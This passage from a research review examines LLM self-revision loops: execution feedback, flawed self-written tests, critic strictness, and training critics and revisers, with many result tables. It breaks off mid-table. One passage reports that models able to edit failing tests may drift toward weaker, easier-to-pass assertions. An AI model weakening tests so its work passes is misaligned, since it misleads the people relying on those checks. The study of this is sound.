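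McAndrews also tried a version without stopping, in which the model had to revise programs that already worked. These are counts of HumanEval problems from single runs:

| Generator and reviser | Passed at first | Net change in forced rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Passed after rounds 1, 2 and 3 with stopping | Working programs that forced revision broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, then Llama 3B | 69 | −6, −7, −22 | 91, 98, 99 | 62% |
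| Llama 3B for both | 76 | −7, −9, −13 | 90, 92, 93 | 43% |
| Qwen 1.5B, then Llama 3B with a separate diagnosis step | 78 | −10, −14, −14 | 96, 100, 102 | 58% |
| Qwen Coder 3B for both | 132 | −7, −10, 0 | 136, 136, 136 | 14% |

Forced revision broke more programs than it fixed in 11 of the 12 rounds, but the totals rose with stopping. Both results follow from the balance between repair and damage. In the second row, the first round with stopping fixed 14 of the 88 failing programs, or 16%. If the forced version fixed as many, its net loss of seven means it broke 21 of the 76 working programs, or 28%. At those rates, revision lowers the score when more than about 37% of the programs already work, and 46% did. Stopping protects the 76 working programs, so the same reviser gains 14.

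The error message may add little beyond the verdict that the program failed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested this by showing code models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters their own failed program with either real execution feedback or a placebo. Pass rates were 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher with real feedback than with the placebo, and none of these differences was reliable. Blind resampling, in which the model doesn't see its failed program, beat the placebo by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 at 3B. It used the least compute at every size, and no other method was reliably more accurate.

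This is the strongest evidence against the third view in the setting that should favor it. Each new program was still run against a real test, so outside evidence helped in choosing when to stop, but these small models got no measurable benefit from reading it. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another placebo-controlled study of small code models, does attribute recovery to facts revealed by running the code. However, a key comparison changed direction in a separate sample, so the study isn't enough to overturn the first result.

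Larger models seem to make more use of the message. Chen, Tao and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to two repairs on a version of MBPP with extra tests. Its score rose from 77.0% to 83.3% when it learned only that its program was wrong, and to 86.0% when it also saw the failed input, the expected output and the actual output. Learning only that the program was wrong thus produced about 70% of the larger gain. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) reports that test feedback gave the highest repair rate overall, 66.6% in one round, but that simply saying the program was wrong did slightly better on HumanEval.

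More detailed feedback doesn't reliably help. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites an earlier study of execution traces, which record the values of a program's variables as it runs. In that study, feedback with traces beat feedback without them in only two of six prompt set-ups, even though traces ought to help locate an assertion error.

### When the tests are wrong

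All these loops had correct tests. In ordinary work, the model often has to write the tests too, and Chen, Tao and colleagues measured how this affects Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on HumanEval. The score rose from 94.5% to 97.6% after two rounds with the benchmark's tests and detailed feedback, but fell to 87.2% with tests the model had written itself.

About 89% of the expected outputs in Claude's tests were correct, but it wrote ten tests per problem, and only 57% of the sets contained no mistake. A single wrong test will fail a working program. On a benchmark where nearly all drafts already work, a failure is more likely to come from a bad test than from a bad program.

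On harder competition problems, where more drafts are wrong, self-written tests can still help. GPT-4o rose from 46.0% to 49.3% after one round when it was told only that its program had failed, but to just 46.4% when it was also given the details of the failure. Accurate details can help, but false ones may lead the model to rewrite a working program to produce the wrong output.

Newer models have not outgrown the problem. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, tested three revision methods on 182 competition problems, with hidden tests for the grading. ConTested has a model write tests and revise both its program and the tests. TextGrad relies on a model's written criticism instead of tests. ExeCRE, the researchers' own method, checks the source of the tests before using them. The figures in brackets count the problems on which a method wrongly criticised a correct program:

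| Model | Single draft | ConTested | TextGrad | ExeCRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 55.6% (104.6) | 69.9% (113.2) | 72.8% (14.0) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.4% | 16.2% (48.4) | 31.5% (50.4) | 32.5% (7.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 7.7% (10.0) | 19.4% (30.0) | 21.0% (1.2) |

With ConTested, GPT-5.2 received false alarms on about 105 problems, nearly as many as the 114 it solved in a single draft, and its accuracy fell by seven points. Dong and colleagues had the same model write and repair the tests, whereas ConTested's original design used a stronger model or a person for the repairs. This makes the trial harsh, but realistic for anyone who has only one model.

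ExeCRE first asks the model for ten brute-force programs, which are too slow for the real task but easier to get right. It runs them on hundreds of small random inputs and estimates each program's error rate from how their outputs agree, using a statistical method designed for people who label the same items. If the best program has an estimated reliability of at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected answers in new tests. Otherwise the loop uses only the few public tests that come with the problem. On one LeetCode problem, a draft that passed every hidden test failed a test built from an unreliable brute-force program. ExeCRE excluded that test, so it left the draft unchanged.

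The number of false alarms alone doesn't predict how much harm they do. TextGrad produced more of them than ConTested for all three models, yet it raised accuracy. A wrong criticism does harm only if the model acts on it, and a model may be more likely to act on a failed test with a definite expected output than on a comment. ExeCRE's advantage over TextGrad is only 1.0 to 2.9 points.

ExeCRE also makes it hard to separate outside evidence from fresh attempts. Running a program shows what it outputs, but the output treated as correct comes from what is in effect a weighted vote among ten programs that the same model wrote. The vote can fail if the programs share a mistake. With GPT-5.2, about 88% of the brute-force programs that ExeCRE accepted were right, compared with only half with Llama-3.1-8B.

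If the model can change a failing test, the loop may also end with a passing test and a program that is no better. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, points out that a failed assertion can come from the test, the program, the environment or a misreading of the requirement. It also warns that repeated repair can favour assertions that are easier to pass.

### Reviewing code without running it

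Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, studied a task in which the model has to work out what a program does just by reading it. A simple compression program turns "aaabbbcc" into "a3b3c2". In the inverse version of the task, the model sees the program and the compressed text and must recover the original. More complicated compression methods require the model to track many changing values.

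The model, QwQ-32B, answered and then reviewed its own answer for up to two rounds. In each round it listed its findings, proposed a fix and decided whether to keep or revise the answer. Maveli and colleagues plot the results for one compression method, where accuracy improved in the first round, especially on the inverse tasks, and then levelled off far below a perfect score. It levelled off even though the loop stopped whenever an answer matched the true one, which kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones.

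The paper concludes that self-review can fix formatting and shallow slips, but that deeper errors need execution feedback or better reasoning. The result fits the third view, but the test was narrow. It used only two rounds, which is few for establishing a plateau. It also limited generation during review to 512 or 1,024 tokens, whereas the first answers could use up to 16,384, and a reasoning model can't retrace a long calculation in so little space. The experiment didn't include a version with execution, although running the compression program on the proposed original would quickly show whether it produces the given text.

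### Work with no cheap test

Outside evidence can be anything a person or program has actually checked, as long as the result could have counted against the draft whatever the model thought of it. This view can therefore apply to writing, analysis and planning, even though most of that work has no test suite.

The result of a database query is a borderline case of outside evidence. Chen, Lin and colleagues had models write queries that had no tests, run them and look at the first rows of the result. In an example from their prompt, the task is to find customers who have both an order "On Road" and an order "Shipped". One of the model's attempts asks for orders with both statuses and returns an empty table, because no single order can have both. The empty table doesn't prove the query wrong, but it adds information that the draft didn't contain, and it leads to a query that looks for the two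 kinds of order separately. The method added 2 to 3 points across the benchmark and 9 on the hardest questions.

Outside evidence reveals only some kinds of error. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) points out that once a program runs, execution does not reveal that it omits a constraint or has the wrong objective. In the customer example, the model's first query asked for either status instead of both, yet it ran and returned a plausible result. The mistake became apparent only when the model compared its explanation of the query with the question.

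For factual questions, the evidence can come from a search. Gou and colleagues let ChatGPT look up passages on the web and revise its answer up to three times. They tried this on 500 questions from each of three sets, and counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly:

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Revised without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
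| Revised with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Search while writing the first answer | 52.0% | 63.7% | 39.1% |
| Vote over ten answers | 52.6% | 75.4% | 35.8% |

Kamoi and colleagues worry that a generator might do just as well if it had the search results from the start, and the fourth row tests this. On HotpotQA it did nearly as well, so most of the gain there came from the search, not the loop. On AmbigNQ, searching to check an existing answer worked much better than searching before answering. On TriviaQA, a vote with no outside evidence matched the loop.

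The same paper contains a result that fits the third view less well. When ChatGPT solved school mathematics problems by writing short programs, revision raised its score from 72.5% to 78.2% with a code interpreter and to 77.0% without one. An older model, text-davinci-003, improved only with the interpreter. Its score rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with it and fell to 68.3% without it.

For a report or an essay, outside evidence might come from opening a cited source to see whether it supports the sentence, recomputing a figure from the data, or asking a reader where they stopped following the argument. A checklist written by a person adds information about what the reader wants, but someone still has to check the draft against it.

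## Does the loop fail at finding faults or at fixing them?

The loop can fail because the critic misses a fault or because the generator doesn't repair it, and the two failures need different remedies. A better critic, a tool or a person can help find unnoticed faults, but does little when the generator receives an accurate critique and returns the same draft.

Early evidence suggested that the loop fails at finding faults. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of simple puzzle. For four of the five kinds, at least three people looked for the first faulty step in each solution. In one solution, the model drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step of sorting four words alphabetically. The annotators had no special expertise, yet they almost always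 agreed. GPT-4, the best of five models at this task, was right only 52.9% of the time.

Tyen and colleagues then tested repair separately. A program cut each solution off just before the faulty step, had PaLM 2 write that step again until it came out different (for at most eight tries), and let it continue to a new answer. For comparison, they also cut the solutions at a random step:

| Puzzle | Recovery rate, true location | Recovery rate, random location | Harm rate, true location | Harm rate, random location |
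|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the location clearly helped, but less than the paper's title suggests. Even with the exact step marked, between 56% and 82% of the wrong solutions stayed wrong. On four of the five puzzles, cutting the solution at a random point achieved about half of the recovery or more. PaLM 2 also received no criticism in this test. It only redid the solution from the marked step onward, so the result doesn't show that it could have acted on a comment.

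Models can be trained to locate errors. Tyen and colleagues trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 on the marked mistakes from four puzzles and tested it on the fifth, using each puzzle as the test in turn. The small model beat the large version on four of the five, though it was still wrong more often than right. On brackets, for example, it scored 33.6% to the large version's 11.0%.

### Revision with and without the marking scheme

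Answers to most requests have no single faulty step. RefineBench (Lee et al., ICLR 2026) covers 1,000 problems in 11 domains. About a third are mathematics, and the rest include essay questions from South Korean universities and the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers edited them by hand. Experts with doctorates judged 96% of a sample of 854 checklist questions appropriate. GPT-4.1 answers the questions for each draft, and a draft passes only if every answer is yes.

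The models had five turns, meaning a first draft and up to four revisions. In the unaided condition, the model learned nothing about its draft and could stop when it was satisfied. In the guided condition, it learned which checklist items it had failed. These are the percentages of drafts that passed, for seven of the 34 models:

| Model | First draft | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
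| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

Averaged across subjects, no model gained more than 2.6 points without help, though Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law. The all-or-nothing score may not reflect some progress, since a draft that improves from five items to nine still fails.

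The loop fails partly because the models stop looking for faults. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn. On a problem about throwing balls into three boxes, it first tried several approaches and repeatedly expressed doubt about its work. By the third turn, it only checked that its earlier solution was consistent and then accepted it.

The gap between the last two columns looks like proof that models can fix faults but can't find them, and Lee and colleagues read it much that way. But guided revision tells a model two things at once: what the grader is looking for, and where the draft falls short. In a further test, they gave two models the complete checklist without saying which items the draft had failed. The models then had to do their own marking:

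| | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 4.7 | 29.5 |
| One revision, unaided | 4.8 | 30.7 |
| One revision, with the checklist | 45.0 | 70.7 |
| One revision, with the failed items | 43.2 | 76.4 |
| Four revisions, unaided | 4.6 | 31.3 |
| Four revisions, with the checklist | 48.2 | 75.8 |
| Four revisions, with the failed items | 69.7 | 94.7 |

After four revisions, the checklist alone had closed about two thirds of the gap between unaided and guided revision for Llama, and 70% for Gemini. So these models were fairly good at finding faults once they knew what counted as one, and much of their apparent inability to find them unaided came from not knowing the marking scheme. To measure how much revision itself contributes, one would have to put the checklist in the first prompt too, as Huang and colleagues did with the missing instruction in Self-Refine's word-list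 task. For the mathematics problems, a checklist item derived from the reference answer may also nearly reveal that answer.

The verdicts mattered more in later rounds. Llama stalled just below 50% with the checklist alone, but kept improving when it also received GPT-4.1's verdicts on what was still missing. When Lee and colleagues named only half of the items, the models did well on those but still did poorly on the others.

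The guided results also show that models differ in how well they fix faults, and that the models with better first drafts are not always better at fixing them. GPT-5 started 8 points ahead of o3-mini and finished 19 points behind, although both received accurate feedback. The reasoning models were limited to 10,000 tokens, which may have affected some of them more than others.

### A precise reviewer whose advice goes unused

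In *Precise but Uncoupled* (July 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues reported a case where better criticism came with worse repair. They compared two ways of organising several copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 4,181 competition problems.

In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes a candidate answer, and a reviewer either approves the answer or returns it with advice. The executor receives the advice in a separate field and can acknowledge it without changing its answer. In the group discussion, three copies share one candidate. Each can approve, reject or revise it, and the group submits it only when all three approve. Both systems can try again if an outside evaluator rejects the submission.

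| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms that changed the next candidate | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Wrong first candidates that the system repaired | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Wrong first candidates that it tried and failed to repair | 40.2% | 48.1% |
| Wrong first candidates where it neglected the criticism | 48.8% | 26.2% |
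| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Tokens per problem | 400,000 | 616,000 |

The pipeline's reviewer raised fewer false alarms, so anyone who evaluated only the reviewers would have chosen the wrong system for this model. Two thirds of that reviewer's useful criticisms left the answer unchanged. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected final answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one.

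Low uptake (how far the next draft changes in the way the criticism asked) explains only part of the difference in repairs. When the pipeline tried to repair a wrong candidate, it succeeded 21% of the time, against 35% for the discussion. If the pipeline had neglected criticism as rarely as the discussion did but kept its own success rate, it would have repaired about 16% of wrong first candidates instead of 11%, which closes a third of the gap to the discussion's 25.7%. The discussion also used 50% more tokens, and its rule of unanimous approval makes criticism hard to ignore whether or not the models understand it.

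Yang and colleagues tried to raise uptake inside the pipeline. When they required the executor to acknowledge each criticism, it did so but changed its answer after only 17.5% of useful criticisms, down from 33.6% in the original pipeline. Accuracy fell to 82.5%. When they instead put the advice directly into the executor's working context, accuracy rose to 86.3% and uptake was 22.7%, which they present as a partial recovery. Uptake was still lower than in the original pipeline, even though accuracy was higher. Uptake is therefore worth measuring, but higher uptake doesn't substitute for more correct answers.

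The gap in uptake was even wider in a smaller replication with Google's Gemma 3 27B, at 9.2% versus 74.2%. The pipeline's reviewer was again more precise, but the overall ranking of the systems changed.

### What happens when the feedback is perfect

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) removed the critic's errors by using only requirements that a program can check completely. Some texts had to reach an exact word count while keeping certain phrases, some had to place given words in given positions, and some had to contain a set number of sentences while avoiding forbidden words or obeying limits on sentence length. After every draft, the program reported all remaining violations. For example, if a draft has 131 words and the target is 120, the program reports both numbers and tells the model to remove 11 words. The model had up to eight revisions, and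 the loop stopped at the first success.

With this feedback, the average success rate over the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Among the other models, size predicted success poorly, with Llama 3.1 8B reaching 75.8% and the larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%.

A model might do well here simply because its first drafts are closer to the target, so Jiang and colleagues also had different models revise identical drafts. On 240 tasks with an exact length, they obtained these success rates:

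| Author of the first draft | Revised by Llama 3.1 8B | Revised by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 33.8%; Qwen3 14B: 17.1%; GLM-4 9B: 12.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 25.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | Qwen3 14B: 15.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | GLM-4 9B: 8.3% |

Neither the critic nor the first draft can explain these differences. Every reviser had the same complete and correct reports, and Llama did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

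To see what the revisers were doing, Jiang and colleagues isolated a single step. They kept a draft of $W$ words fixed and varied only the target $N$. The requested change is then

$$c = N - W,$$

and a perfect reviser changes the length by exactly $c$. Real models have their own habits. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when asked to shorten a text and to add too little when asked to lengthen it. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for any request between removing 10 words and adding 20. These patterns held on 48 texts that the researchers had not used to discover them, so they are stable traits of the models and not random slips.

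In 79% to 90% of the failed runs, depending on the kind of task, the model also produced an exact copy of an earlier draft. In runs that had begun to repeat, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation but kept the current draft and its report. On the exact-length tasks, this raised the rate of escaping the repetition on the next step by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and by 5 points for GLM, to 8.3%. On the other tasks, the same deletion made some models more likely to escape and others less likely.

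Word counts are an imperfect test because language models process tokens, not words, so a model may accept the feedback and still miscount. The strongest models had almost no trouble with it. Together with the guided scores on RefineBench, this suggests that strong models usually have more trouble finding a fault than fixing it when a full description of the fault nearly supplies the fix. When the fix needs a new idea, as in a hard proof, an accurate description of the fault may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Feedback Friction*, in which models kept their wrong answers even though the critic had access to the right ones.

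### Training critics on the revisions they cause

If a critic's comments are accurate but don't help the generator revise, one remedy is to train the critic on the results of the revisions. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) first tried the usual method of training a model to imitate about 10,000 good critiques. On AIME 2025, with Qwen2.5-14B as the generator, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critics often reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, and their advice was vague.

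The 80.6% is less impressive than it sounds because the generator solved only 14.4% of these problems. On a representative sample of its solutions, a critic that rejected everything would have scored about 86%. A reasoning model that solved about half of the problems gives a fairer test. With that model, imitation raised verdict accuracy from 71.5% to 78.9%, while accuracy after revision changed by about a point, falling in one of the paper's tables and rising in another.

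Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the critic tries many critiques and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Let $c$ be 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $\hat{c}$ be the critic's verdict, and let $y_1, \dots, y_m$ be the answers from $m$ revisions made with its advice. With $a$ as the correct answer, the reward is

$$\mathbb{1}(\hat{c} = c) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(y_i = a),$$

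where the second term counts only if the critic has correctly rejected a wrong solution. Setting $\lambda = 0$ rewards the verdict alone, and $\lambda = 1$ also rewards successful revisions.

Accuracy after revision rose from an untreated baseline of 14.4% to 18.5% with the verdict reward, and to 21.2% after further training with both the verdict and revision rewards. A control that continued with only the verdict reward for as long reached 19.6%, so rewarding revisions added 1.6 points on this test, and 1.3 and 2.1 points on two others. About three quarters of the gain over the baseline needed no revision reward. The average critique also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 over the training, so some of the benefit probably comes from checking at greater length.

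Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic of computer programs called CTRL. They kept the generator fixed and rewarded the critic when the revised program passed its tests. In use, the critic doesn't see any test results. On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, the generator (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) solved 7.88% at the first attempt. The rates below come from Xie and colleagues' counts of repaired and broken programs after one revision:

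| Feedback | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test output | 2.6% | 16.9% | 8.97% |
| Generator's critique, written with the test output | 4.2% | 0% | 11.76% |
| Generator's own critique | 2.5% | 23.1% | 8.36% |
| Critic trained by imitation | 3.8% | 38.5% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 5.3% | 26.1% | 10.67% |
| CTRL | 5.1% | 10.8% | 11.76% |

CTRL led to twice as many repairs as the generator's own critique, but its advantage over GPT-4o came entirely from breaking fewer working programs. Few programs worked to begin with, so the rates of breakage are based on small numbers. Still, they suggest that CTRL learned when to leave a program alone as well as how to improve one.

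The first two rows matter for the view that revision improves the output because of outside evidence. Both use the tests, but the generator used the results better when it first turned the raw output into a written critique. An accurate error message can therefore fail to help the generator because of its form.

After five rounds with CTRL, the generator solved 16.24%, compared with 9.21% after five rounds of criticising itself. Five full rounds take 11 calls, so comparing either figure with the single attempt doesn't hold compute equal. Five rounds with CTRL also raised GPT-4o's score from 20.61% to 25.45%, even though CTRL had not trained with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o's own criticism left its score unchanged. But on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o did slightly better with its own critiques than with CTRL's.

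### Fitting the critic to the writer

Prose has no such tests to supply the reward. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) began *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* by testing the critic and the reviser separately on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks. With the same draft and reviser, a larger critic wrote critiques that a judge model rated as better, but the revised texts improved little on average. A larger reviser given the same critique followed the advice more closely, and the texts improved much more.

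They then trained a critic for one particular generator, Qwen3-8B. A judge model read the request, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It rewarded the critic if the criticism was valid, the generator followed it, and the criticised aspect got better. Kim and colleagues tested the result on identical drafts, which scored 72.33 out of 100 on average:

| What the generator received | Score after revision | Gain |
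|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different text | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Critique from gpt-oss-120b | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| Critique from the trained 8B critic | 75.11 | +2.78 |

This is one of the cleanest tests of whether critiques improve revisions. Revising without a critique produced about a third of the 2.78-point gain, and revising with a critique of the wrong text did worse than revising with none. The remaining 1.8 points depended on comments about the draft being revised. However, the total gain is modest, and an evaluator model assigned the scores.

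Kim and colleagues also trained critics for two smaller generators, and used each of these and Qwen3-8B's own critic to help train Qwen3-8B. The model's first drafts, written without any critique, improved by 2.29 points with the critic trained for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, by 2.75 with the one trained for Qwen3-4B, and by 3.63 with its own. So most of the benefit remained when the critic had been trained for a different generator.

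### Training the model to revise

The alternative is to train the reviser. An earlier method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several turns. *ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple version of the idea. The model solves a batch of mathematics problems and learns from which answers were right. It then receives one of its own solutions to each problem, with a general instruction to review and improve it, and learns from whether the new answer is right. The instruction doesn't reveal whether the first solution was correct.

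Jiao and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that practises only the first attempt. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B on AIME problems. They give the chance that at least one of four sampled solutions is right:

| Training | First solutions | After one revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 29.2% | 45.3% | +16.1 |
| GRPO | 39.1% | 48.9% | +9.9 |
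| ThinkTwice | 44.1% | 60.4% | +16.3 |

Ordinary training improved the first solutions but reduced the gain from revision. ThinkTwice improved the first solutions more and still gained as much from revision as the released model did. The harm rate on its training problems fell almost to zero. With a different model, OLMo3-7B, ThinkTwice's lead over GRPO after revision was smaller, 49.3% to 46.0%.

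The margin over GRPO comes from a fair comparison, since both models revised once. The gain from revision is harder to interpret, because four revised solutions take eight calls and should be compared with eight fresh solutions. Some revisions also just completed an unfinished solution.

Jiao and colleagues tested revising separately from drafting by having each trained model revise the other models' solutions. ThinkTwice was the best reviser, whichever model had written the draft. But it doesn't have to write a critique before revising, and its reward depends only on the final answer, so the results can't show whether it learned to find more errors or to fix more of the errors it found.

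### How to tell the failures apart on a new task

Suppose a team's loop produces poor summaries of contracts and nobody knows why. The team could collect about 100 faulty first drafts and have a person mark the main fault in each. Let $d$ be the share of drafts in which the critic names that fault, $r_1$ the recovery rate when it does, and $r_0$ the recovery rate when it doesn't. The overall recovery rate is

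$$R = d\,r_1 + (1-d)\,r_0.$$

Suppose the critic finds 40% of faults ($d = 0.4$), and the generator repairs 80% of the faults the critic finds ($r_1 = 0.8$) and 10% of those it misses ($r_0 = 0.1$). The loop then repairs 38% of the drafts. A critic that found every fault could raise this to 80%, while a generator that repaired every fault the critic found would raise it only to 46%. If instead $d = 0.9$ and $r_1 = 0.2$, with $r_0$ unchanged, the loop repairs 19%. Finding every fault would raise this only to 20%, while repairing every fault the critic found would raise it to 91%.

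The 80% is probably too hopeful, because the faults a critic notices may also be the easier ones to repair. To check this, the team should have the generator revise the same drafts several times from scratch, each time with different help:

1. no comment, only a request to improve the draft
2. the critic's comment
3. the critic's comment on some other draft
4. the written criteria for a good summary, without a verdict
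5. the person's description of the fault, without a suggested repair

The grader should not know which help the generator received, and should look for new faults as well as the old one. If the person's description works much better than the critic's comment, the critic is missing faults. If the criteria work nearly as well as the description, the simplest remedy is to put them in the first prompt. If the critic's comment works no better than a comment on another draft, its content isn't helping, even if it looks like good criticism.

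If many drafts are still faulty after the generator revises them using the person's description, the team should compare them with the originals. An unchanged passage means that the generator didn't act on the description, so a different reviser or a clearer instruction may help. If the generator rewrote the passage but still got it wrong, that suggests it could interpret the description but couldn't correct the fault.

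## How strict should the critic be?

If a critic misses faults, a developer can make it stricter by lowering the threshold at which it objects. Suppose the critic rates its suspicion of each draft from 0 to 10. If it objects only at 8 or above, it flags only drafts with glaring faults. If it objects at 3 or above, it flags nearly every bad draft, along with many good ones that merely look odd. The developer can move the threshold by rewording the critic's instructions, changing the pass mark, or running several checks and objecting if any of them finds a fault. A better critic, by contrast, can catch more faults without raising more false alarms.

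### When an objection pays

Let $A$ again be the share of drafts that are right. Let $s$ be the share of wrong drafts that the critic flags, and $f$ the share of right drafts that it flags. The generator revises only flagged drafts. It repairs a flagged wrong draft with probability $r$ and damages a flagged right draft with probability $d$. The recovery rate is then $sr$ and the harm rate is $fd$, so a round raises accuracy when

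$$(1-A)\,s\,r > A\,f\,d.$$

The same reasoning shows whether to tighten the threshold. If a stricter setting flags an extra share $\Delta s$ of the wrong drafts and an extra share $\Delta f$ of the right ones, it beats the laxer setting when

$$\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta f} > \frac{A}{1-A}\cdot\frac{d}{r}.$$

The left side usually shrinks as a critic gets stricter, because it flags the clearest faults first. The right side grows with $A$, so the critic should be more lenient when the drafts are better.

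Take 1,000 drafts and a generator that repairs half of the wrong drafts it revises ($r = 0.5$) and damages 40% of the right ones ($d = 0.4$). The strict critic below catches far more faults, but it loses to the lax one when most drafts are already right:

| | Strict critic | Lax critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged | 90% | 50% |
| Right drafts flagged | 30% | 5% |
| 800 right at the start: repaired, damaged | 90, 96 | 50, 16 |
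| Net change | −6 | +34 |
| 400 right at the start: repaired, damaged | 270, 48 | 150, 8 |
| Net change | +222 | +142 |

The two critics do equally well when two thirds of the drafts are right. When more than that are right, the lax critic does better, even though it misses half of the errors.

### Measured rates for code review

Studies rarely report all four quantities, but Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, does for short Python and Java programs. Six models reviewed working programs and programs with a planted bug. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and another also asked the reviewer to explain the fault and fix it. After corrections to the benchmark's labels, the rates were:

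| | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs flagged ($s$) | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Working programs flagged ($f$) | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Fixes to buggy programs that passed the tests ($r$) | | 93.1% |
| Edits to working programs that failed or didn't run ($d$) | | 28.9% |

If 90 of 100 programs work, the reviewers that explain and fix will flag about five of the 90 and break one or two of them, while repairing nine of the ten buggy ones. At these rates, revision fixes more programs than it breaks until about 98% of the programs are right. This is encouraging for the loop, but the conditions were easy, with short programs and old, public benchmarks. The estimate of $d$ is also imprecise, since it rests on only 121 edits and has a 95% interval from 14% to 44%.

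Asking the reviewers for an explanation and a fix made them stricter, even though nobody told them to be. They flagged 0.2 percentage points more of the buggy programs and 2.2 points more of the working ones. If the repair and damage rates were the same for both prompts, the stricter one would give better results only when fewer than about a quarter of the programs worked. A developer might still prefer it, because an explanation and a proposed fix make an objection easier to check.

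*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the study Farrag replicated, found that the same change of prompt raised the average share of working programs flagged from 41.9% to 60.7%. In Farrag's replication with newer models, the share rose from 14.9% to 20.3% under the original labels and scoring. The proportional increase is similar, but the newer models started from a much lower rate. In the original study, the reasons models gave for flagging working programs included slowness that no requirement ruled out, rounding, and off-by-one errors that weren't there. In mathematics, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a similar problem, "over-strict penalization", in which a verifier rejects a valid proof because it omits routine steps.

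### Some false alarms are true

The measured value of $f$ depends on who decided which drafts were correct. Farrag found faults in 79 programs that had been labeled correct and had passed a first audit of the labels. Before that correction, the reviewers seemed to flag 10.6% of working programs with the verdict-only prompt and 16.0% with the longer one, about three times the corrected rates. Many of the objections counted as false alarms were correct. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, though, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a reviewer had already rejected.

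The same thing happened with proofs. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made a verifier stricter by running several checks and rejecting a proof if any check found an error. Their best version checks the whole proof, then its halves and quarters, and stops at the first error. On olympiad solutions, GPT-5-mini caught 84% of wrong proofs, up from about 68% (implied by the published scores), but it also rejected 14% of right ones, up from 8%. If revision broke rejected right proofs as often as it fixed rejected wrong ones, the stricter verifier would improve the results overall as long as fewer than about 72% of the proofs were right.

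They then read some of the right proofs that the verifiers had rejected, to see whether the objections had any basis:

| Verifier | Serious error that the human graders missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
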